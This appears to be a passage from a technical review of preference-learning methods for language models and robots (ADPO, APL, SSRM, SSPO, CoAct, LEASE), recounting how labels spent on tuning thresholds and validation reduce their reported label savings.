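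The collapses also show that an AI judge can badly mislead a developer who uses it for validation. In one Gemma-2B run, the average response was initially 206 characters long, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred the model to its starting version more than 70% of the time. A developer who chose checkpoints by that win rate could have picked a model that no longer answered. A few human labels would have revealed the problem.

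Each cycle of selecting labels and updating the model also took 181 seconds with APL, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, and they are right when APL saves no labels. But for a developer who pays human labelers, three more minutes on one graphics processor costs so little that APL would pay for itself if it saved even one or two human labels per cycle.

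Oh and colleagues tested only one active strategy, on two datasets, and they acknowledge that larger models could behave differently. The result doesn't rule out DRTS, DeltaUCB or the methods based on Fisher information.

### The same questions for each experiment

The table sets out how the researchers chose the active method's settings and whether they counted the labels involved.

| Experiment | Reported saving | Settings of the active method | How they were chosen | Tuning labels counted? | Tuning of the baseline |
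|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADPO, 2024 | 48% | Query threshold | Not stated; four values compared on the reported benchmarks | No | Same learning rate and $\beta$ |
| ADPO, 2025, larger dataset | 74% | Query threshold | Not stated; eight values compared on the reported benchmarks | No | Same learning rate and $\beta$ |
| ADPO, 2025, smaller dataset | 46% | Query threshold | Not stated | No | Same learning rate and $\beta$ |
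| DRTS and DeltaUCB, for DPO | 83% | Three, in 12 combinations | On the reported benchmarks | No | Same DPO settings, tuned on the original UltraFeedback pairs |
| DRTS and DeltaUCB, for reward models | 33% | Three, in 12 combinations | On the reported benchmark | No | Reward model settings tuned on the same benchmark |
| APL, online DPO | None | Numbers of candidates, prompts and pairs | Not stated | No | Same training settings |

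None of these studies counts the labels used to tune the active method, but the baselines look fair in one respect, because they share the active method's main training settings. The active method's extra tuning is in its selection rule, which random sampling doesn't have.

### How both results can be true

In Ji and colleagues' comparison of ADPO with other methods, APL averaged 62.89 on the three benchmarks with 30,000 labels, while DPO averaged 62.80 with 62,000. This suggests that APL saves about half the labels, but Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from APL over random selection.

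These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Ji and colleagues compared half the labels with all of them, and their own learning curves show DPO's scores leveling off after roughly 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the benchmark. If the second half of the labels adds little, any reasonable way of choosing half will match the full dataset, including a random choice. To show that the selection rule deserves the credit, a study has to compare it with an equal number of random labels. (On MT-Bench, APL scored 6.80 and full DPO 7.41, so even the match with the full dataset depended on the benchmark.)

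The source of the responses matters too. Melikidze and colleagues did compare their rules with random selection, and their rules performed much better. Their candidates came from 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the pool included some very good and very bad responses. On the judge's five-point scale, DRTS's preferred responses averaged 4.75 and its rejected ones 1.97, compared with 4.52 and 3.56 for random pairs. The results were much worse when the researchers used only the 15 largest models. In online DPO, all the candidates for a prompt come from one model, so they are probably more alike, and a rule that selects pairs with large score gaps has fewer such pairs to choose from.

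A large label saving can outweigh the labels used for a moderate amount of tuning. If DRTS needs 10,000 labels and random selection needs 60,000, a developer could use 5,000 more to choose settings and still save 75%. ADPO's advantage over the DPO checkpoint in the 2024 experiment is too small to outweigh the labels used for such tuning.

When active and random selection perform equally well with the same number of labels, active selection saves no labels to offset those spent on tuning. Oh and colleagues might have found a benefit if they had tuned APL more carefully, but APL would then have to beat random selection given the same total number of labels, including those spent on tuning.

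## Recounting the savings of pseudo-labelled preferences

A confidence threshold for pseudo-labels, unlike a query threshold, doesn't change which labels a developer buys, so $D$ is zero and any hidden cost comes from validation. ADPO is an exception because it uses one threshold for both querying and pseudo-labelling. The number of validation labels needed hardly depends on the size of the training set, so a few hundred of them may be trivial for one method but cancel the saving for another.

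### A saving of 131,000 labels

To test their self-training method, SSRM, He et al. started with about 700,000 labeled preference pairs and hid most of the labels. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they kept one-sixteenth of the labels, trained a reward model on them, and ran three rounds of self-training with a confidence threshold of 0.8. They scored each model on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

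| Llama 3 reward model | True labels | Pseudo-labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 51.99 |
| Supervised, one-sixteenth of the labels | 43,750 | 0 | 68.83 |
| SSRM, round 1 | 43,750 | 51,400 | 78.98 |
| SSRM, round 2 | 43,750 | 247,000 | 82.78 |
| SSRM, round 3 | 43,750 | 308,000 | 84.19 |
| Supervised, one-quarter of the labels | 175,000 | 0 | 83.72 |
| Supervised, all labels | 700,000 | 0 | 86.21 |

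SSRM didn't match training on all the labels, so the fair comparison is with the supervised model that used a quarter of them. SSRM scored 0.47 points higher than that model with 131,250 fewer labels, a saving of 75%. A lead that small could easily be due to chance on a test of this size, but the saving holds as long as the two models are about equally good.

He et al. say they chose 0.8 to keep the pseudo-labels reliable, and they describe no comparison with other values. If they had tried several values on RewardBench, counting all 2,985 items as validation labels would use up about 2% of the labels saved and lower the saving from 75% to 73%. A developer with a specialized task could buy 10,000 validation labels and still save 69%, even if the baseline needed none.

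The same threshold let in 8% of the unlabeled pairs in the first round and 47% in the third, because the model had become more confident. To see whether that confidence was justified, He and colleagues compared the probabilities of a smaller model, Gemma 2B, with the true labels. Before self-training, the model was right more often than its mid-range probabilities implied, and afterward its accuracy matched them closely. ADPO's model, however, was overconfident about its pseudo-labels. A developer would have to buy labels to repeat this check, but a few hundred would reveal serious miscalibration.

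### The order in which to buy labels

Choosing the starting fraction could also cost far more than choosing the threshold. He et al. found that the Llama model trained on a quarter of the labels was already within 2.5 points of the fully supervised one, so they cut the starting set to one-sixteenth to leave more room for improvement. A developer who followed the same steps would have bought that quarter, 175,000 labels, before starting SSRM and would save nothing.

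A developer trying to save labels would instead buy a small set of labels first, self-train, measure the result, and buy more only if the model wasn't good enough. The first 43,750 labels would stay in the training set, so $D$ would still be zero. Deciding when to stop would require a validation set, but its few thousand labels would again be a small fraction of the saving.

The quarter-data run matters more for judging how widely the 75% figure applies. He et al. chose a starting point from which self-training could add a lot. From a quarter of the labels, it could have added only about 2.5 points, if full supervision is the ceiling. A developer with a new task doesn't know where performance will level off, so they can't predict the saving.

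The number of labels saved by self-training can vary, as Gemma 2B shows. With 175,000 labels, its reward model scored 52.44, barely better than guessing. Three rounds of self-training raised the score to 62.54, compared with 65.76 for full supervision, but accuracy on a category of difficult chat prompts stayed near 36%, below chance. He et al. don't report how many labels supervised training would need to reach 62.54. In a separate test with one round of self-training, using half the labels nearly matched full supervision, which suggests a saving closer to 50%.

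The better reward model also led to a better language model. He and colleagues used each Gemma reward model to label data for DPO, and the resulting language models scored 1.76 on MT-Bench with the reward model that had no self-training and 2.29 with the self-trained one. Both are poor scores on a ten-point scale, but the starting model had scored only 1.41.

### A threshold computed from the training pairs

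*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* presents a method called SSPO, which uses far fewer labels and applies its threshold to single responses instead of pairs. The researchers trained three language models on 611 labeled pairs, 1% of UltraFeedback, together with 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat, a collection of example conversations. SSPO computes its threshold in three steps:

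1. Score both responses in every labeled pair, which gives one set of rewards for winners and another for losers.
2. Turn each set into a smooth distribution by placing a small bell curve on every reward and averaging the curves. This is kernel density estimation.
3. Pick the threshold that puts the smallest share of responses on the wrong side.

In symbols, the threshold is

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_{\delta}\Big[\,p\,\hat F_w(\delta) + (1-p)\big(1-\hat F_l(\delta)\big)\Big]$$

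Here $\hat F_w(\delta)$ and $\hat F_l(\delta)$ are the estimated shares of winners and losers with rewards below $\delta$, and $p$ is the assumed share of good responses in the unpaired data. The researchers recompute the threshold on every batch and smooth it with a running average, because rewards shift during training.

The labeled pairs are already in the training set, so the threshold adds nothing to the full label count. The 611 pairs also include the validation data that the researchers used to select the final model. SSPO's reported label count therefore covers both $n$ and $V$, which is rare in this field.

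Estimating the threshold this way has two weaknesses. The model trains on the same pairs used for the estimate, so it will probably separate their winners and losers more cleanly than it does new responses. The threshold is also applied across different prompts, while preference labels only compare responses to the same prompt. SSPO's reward is based on the average log-probability of a response's tokens, so a good answer to an unusual question can score lower than a bad answer to an ordinary one.

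### Nine standard deviations

SSPO's theorem guarantees a threshold that separates every labeled winner from every labeled loser, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, only if the average rewards of the two groups are far enough apart. If both groups have spread $\sigma$ and the threshold lies halfway between their averages, at a distance $t$ from each, the condition is

$$2n\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2} \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \ge \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2n/\alpha)}$$

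With 611 pairs and $\alpha$ at 0.05, $t$ has to be at least 4.5 standard deviations, which puts the averages about nine standard deviations apart. If rewards are normally distributed, a model with that much separation would rank the loser above the winner in only about one pair in ten billion. More labels make the condition stricter because the threshold has to separate all of them. With 6,113 pairs, the gap has to be about ten standard deviations.

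Real reward models don't come close to this separation. If a model scores a random winner above a random loser 75% of the time, the average scores of winners and losers are only about one standard deviation apart, and even the best threshold misclassifies 32% of single responses. The pseudo-labels would then be wrong more often than the model's pairwise comparisons. The researchers call the theorem a conceptual foundation, and SSPO doesn't need perfect separation to work. But the theorem gives a developer no reason to expect accurate pseudo-labels from 611 pairs, so the evidence for SSPO has to come from the experiments.

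### Settings that SSPO leaves open

SSPO has other settings to tune. The researchers tried learning rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-4}$ and reported results for the best one. They don't say whether they chose it by validation loss, using labels already in the 611, or by the benchmark scores they report. The benchmarks use GPT-4 models as judges, so a developer building a general assistant could copy either procedure without buying more human labels.

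For a specialized assistant, people might have to judge each candidate model's responses. The baselines need a learning rate too, so only tuning SSPO's additional settings reduces the number of labels saved. The researchers varied these settings by model, dataset and number of labels, training SSPO for one, two or three epochs with one of three decay rates, which set how quickly training shifts from labeled pairs to pseudo-labels. They trained every baseline for one epoch, although two repeat their training in rounds. Trying all nine combinations of epochs and decay rate would add eight candidates. At 500 judgments each, these would require 4,000 more labels, lowering the saving from 90% (611 labels instead of 6,113) to 25%.

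A developer could probably skip most of that search. Replacing the decay schedule with fixed, equal weights lowered Mistral 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length, only from 26.7% to 26.0%. The assumed share of good responses matters more. With 6,113 labels, Mistral's win rate was 25.6% at a share of 0.1, 30.0% at 0.5 and 25.7% at 0.9. But 0.5 was best or tied for best on all three language models, and even the worst value beat the best competing method's 19.1%, so a developer can use 0.5 without tuning. The researchers report no such test for the number of epochs.

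They also ran a small artificial experiment in which GPT-2 had to learn to prefer the shortest of ten random words to the longest. In one version, they swapped the winner and loser in half of the training pairs, so the labels carried no information about which word to prefer. Yet all 12 accuracies they report for four methods were above 50%, and SSPO reached 75.7% with only ten pairs. GPT-2 may already have favored short words, or the researchers may have chosen settings using clean validation labels. In the version without swapped labels, SSPO's best learning rate with ten pairs was 20 times its best rate with 50, so the choice of learning rate mattered. The researchers don't give the size of the validation set.

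### The same responses without a threshold

The most useful comparison for judging SSPO is in an appendix, where the researchers give DPO the same unpaired responses. This version treats every UltraChat response as a good example to imitate, so it uses no threshold or pseudo-labels. The table shows the length-adjusted win rates for Mistral 7B. SPA, a competing method, repeatedly generates new responses and labels them itself.

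| Method | Uses UltraChat responses | 611 labels | 6,113 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SPA | No | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| DPO plus imitation | Yes | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | Yes | 26.7 | 30.0 |

The reported saving of about 90% is based on SSPO with 611 labels beating every baseline that used 6,113 in the main experiment. But adding imitation to DPO closes 9.5 points of SSPO's 9.7-point lead over DPO with 611 labels. SSPO's lead over DPO plus imitation is somewhat larger on unadjusted win rates, at 1.1 to 1.2 points. The label saving therefore comes mainly from the extra responses, and a developer could get nearly all of it without any threshold.

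The ordinary DPO baseline was also weak. It received about ten updates, from one epoch over 611 pairs in batches of 64, at a learning rate of 0.0000005. SSPO received about 670 updates, over two epochs that included the unpaired responses, at a learning rate 20 times as high. Training DPO for longer on the same 611 pairs would have required no extra labels and might have narrowed the gap.

The advantage also depends on the model. With 611 labels, Llama 3 scored 14.8 with SSPO and 14.9 with SSRM, so SSPO saved no labels relative to its closest competitor. With 6,113 labels, SSPO was clearly ahead, at 20.7 compared with 16.7 for the best alternative.

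### A development set larger than the saving

A method that combines pseudo-labels with active learning can have both kinds of hidden cost. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, propose one for reasoning problems with a definite answer. Each round of their method, CoAct, works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to each problem.
2. A response with the most common final answer becomes the winner, and one with the least common answer becomes the loser.
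3. If the share of responses that agree with the winner reaches a threshold, the pair can serve as a pseudo-label.
4. The developer buys 300 labels. Half are for the pairs below the threshold with the least agreement. The other half are for pairs above it whose problems are least like those the model is known to have answered correctly.

The labels came from GPT-5, which also saw the correct answers. Leaving the answers out made little difference.

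Xu and colleagues compare methods at equal numbers of purchased labels, but their results also show how many labels CoAct saves. On the math benchmark GSM8K, Llama 3 reached 34.6% accuracy with 1,200 labels chosen over four rounds of random selection. With CoAct it reached 37.6% with only 600, so CoAct saved at least half. But after each epoch the researchers also tested the model on a development set of 800 problems with known answers, and used the results to choose a checkpoint. Random selection used the same development set, so counting it for both methods still leaves 600 labels saved, but lowers the saving from 50% to 30%. If random selection could do as well with a fixed number of epochs and no development set, CoAct would need 200 more labels than random selection.

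The development labels are correct answers, not preference labels, so they may cost more or less to collect. They could still be used for training. When the model gets a problem right on some attempts and wrong on others, a program can use the known answer to form a preference pair. Xu and colleagues don't include an equal-label baseline, which would train on such pairs from the 800 development problems.

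They set the threshold at four of eight responses for GSM8K and MATH (competition problems), and at five of eight for WebInstruct (physics problems). They acknowledge that it needs tuning for each dataset, but say that performance is fairly stable over reasonable values. For MATH, they set aside development problems to choose checkpoints and tune settings, presumably including the threshold. They don't say which problems they used to choose the threshold for the other two datasets.

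Trying a second threshold for one round adds at most 150 labels if at least 150 pairs fall below each threshold, because the 150 pairs with the least agreement are then the same for both. After that round, the two models generate different responses, so the pairs that need labels differ too. Running a rejected threshold for all four rounds could add up to 1,050 labels used only in the discarded run, more than the 600 saved. But a short trial can mislead. On MATH, Llama 3 did worse with CoAct than with random selection for the first two rounds and did not do better until the third.

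To explain why pseudo-labels help, Xu and colleagues calculate that one with a random error rate of $\epsilon$ is worth $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ of a correct label. GPT-5 disagreed with about 20% of the pairs that Llama 3 constructed in the first round on GSM8K. At that error rate, the 565 pseudo-labels in the round would be worth about 200 correct labels. This is only a rough guide, since the model's mistakes aren't random. By the fourth round, CoAct's search for suspicious pairs above the threshold was finding mostly wrong ones, with an error rate of 83% on GSM8K. (The theorem also derives its guaranteed improvement by dividing one upper bound by another, which doesn't prove anything about the ratio of the true values.)

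The WebInstruct results are weak evidence of which method is best. The test set has 156 problems, and with Llama 3, CoAct beat the next-best method by 1.1 points, or fewer than two problems.

### Thresholds for robots

Robotics researchers used pseudo-labels for preferences before language model researchers did. Their preference labels compare two short clips of a robot's behavior. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated robots with a reward model that learned from both labels and pseudo-labels. On one difficult manipulation task, the robot succeeded almost every time after a few hundred labels, while the same algorithm without SURF's additions succeeded about half the time.

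Park and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.999 for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah, and 0.99 for the other tasks. Their list of settings doesn't include a reason for the difference. Researchers often choose settings for each task by comparing results on it, which needs no human labels in a simulation. Here, a program generated the preference labels from the true reward, and the researchers could measure each robot's success directly.

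With a human teacher, trying even one more threshold could require many more labels. The reward model affects what the robot does next, so a second run would produce different clips that need new labels. SURF also chooses which clips to label by how much the predictions of several reward models differ, which makes the runs differ further. If two runs share no labels, trying both thresholds doubles the number of labels needed, and any saving of less than 50% disappears.

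Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) give much more information about their thresholds in *LEASE*. They trained simulated robots from recorded behavior with 100 preference labels instead of 2,000. Their method first learns to predict how the robot moves and uses those predictions to generate new clips. Three reward models then label pairs of clips. A pseudo-label goes into training only if the models' average confidence is above one threshold and the spread of their predictions is below another.

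The researchers considered two values for each threshold. The table shows the results for two tasks with the learning algorithm CQL, on a scale where 0 is the performance of a robot acting at random and 100 is that of an expert.

| Training | Walking | Handling a pen |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 labels, no pseudo-labels | 76.0 | 138.3 |
| 100 labels, no pseudo-labels | 77.4 | 128.1 |
| LEASE, confidence above 0.85, spread below 0.05 | 78.4 | 127.0 |
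| LEASE, confidence above 0.95, spread below 0.05 | 70.6 | 130.6 |
| LEASE, confidence above 0.85, spread below 0.08 | 72.4 | 122.9 |
| LEASE, confidence above 0.95, spread below 0.08 | 70.3 | 125.8 |

On each task, only one of the four combinations beat using no pseudo-labels, and the winner differed between tasks. The researchers chose the winning combination for each task, which they could do without labels because the simulator provides the true reward. But people usually turn to preference labels because they can't write down a reward. A developer without one would have to ask people to compare the trained robots, and a wrong guess could leave the walking robot seven points worse than using no pseudo-labels.

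Liu and colleagues offer rules for choosing the thresholds. They use the higher confidence threshold for manipulation tasks, whose rewards are simpler, and the stricter limit on spread for CQL, which keeps the robot close to the recorded behavior. Under these rules, LEASE with CQL matched or beat training without pseudo-labels on all 12 datasets. This is some evidence that the rules transfer, although Liu and colleagues don't say whether they chose the rules before seeing the other ten results.

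The 95% reduction in labels is also only partly due to LEASE. Averaged over the six walking and running datasets, CQL scored 64.5 with 2,000 labels and 59.4 with 100, and LEASE raised the 100-label score to 64.4. About 70% of that gain came from a single dataset, on which scores varied widely between runs. With another algorithm, IQL, LEASE scored only 66.4 on the same six datasets, compared with 77.9 for 2,000 labels, so more labels would still have helped.

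### The same 500 labels in four projects

Suppose tuning a threshold or another setting took 500 validation labels for each of these methods and none for the baseline. The table shows how much of each method's saving those labels would use up. It omits SURF because SURF's success rates don't show how many labels it saved.

| Method | Labels used, compared with the baseline | Labels saved | Share of the saving used by 500 labels |
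|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM, Llama 3 | 43,750 instead of 175,000 | 131,250 | 0.4% |
| SSPO, Mistral | 611 instead of 6,113 | 5,502 | 9% |
| LEASE, compared with the full set of labels | 100 instead of 2,000 | 1,900 | 26% |
| CoAct, Llama 3 on GSM8K | 600 instead of 1,200 | 600 | 83% |
| LEASE, compared with no pseudo-labels | 20 instead of 100 | 80 | 625% |

The last row uses a test in which LEASE scored 63.6 on the walking and running datasets with only 20 labels, while CQL scored 59.4 with 100 labels and no pseudo-labels. That is impressive, but the 80 labels saved wouldn't be enough for much validation. Liu and colleagues used 200 held-out pairs just to measure how reward-model accuracy changed with the number of labels.

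For SSRM on Llama 3, the hidden labeling cost is negligible no matter how He and colleagues chose the threshold. SSPO's threshold adds no labeling cost, and tuning its other settings would add a significant one only if people had to judge many candidate models. For CoAct and LEASE, tuning on a new task could cancel the saving unless the published settings suit that task. SURF could have the same problem, but Park and colleagues don't describe their settings in enough detail to tell.

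A developer with few labels might hope to avoid tuning by borrowing SSRM's threshold of 0.8. The SSPO paper did this when it used SSRM as a baseline. With 611 labels, Mistral's win rate was 14.9 with SSRM and 17.0 with ordinary DPO. Llama 3's win rate was higher with SSRM (14.9 compared with 12.1), but its MT-Bench score was lower (6.2 compared with 8.0). The comparison may be unfair to SSRM, because the researchers didn't tune its threshold and had reason to want their own method to win. Still, He and colleagues themselves warn that a reward model trained on too few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels, and a threshold that worked after 43,750 labels may not filter them out after 611.
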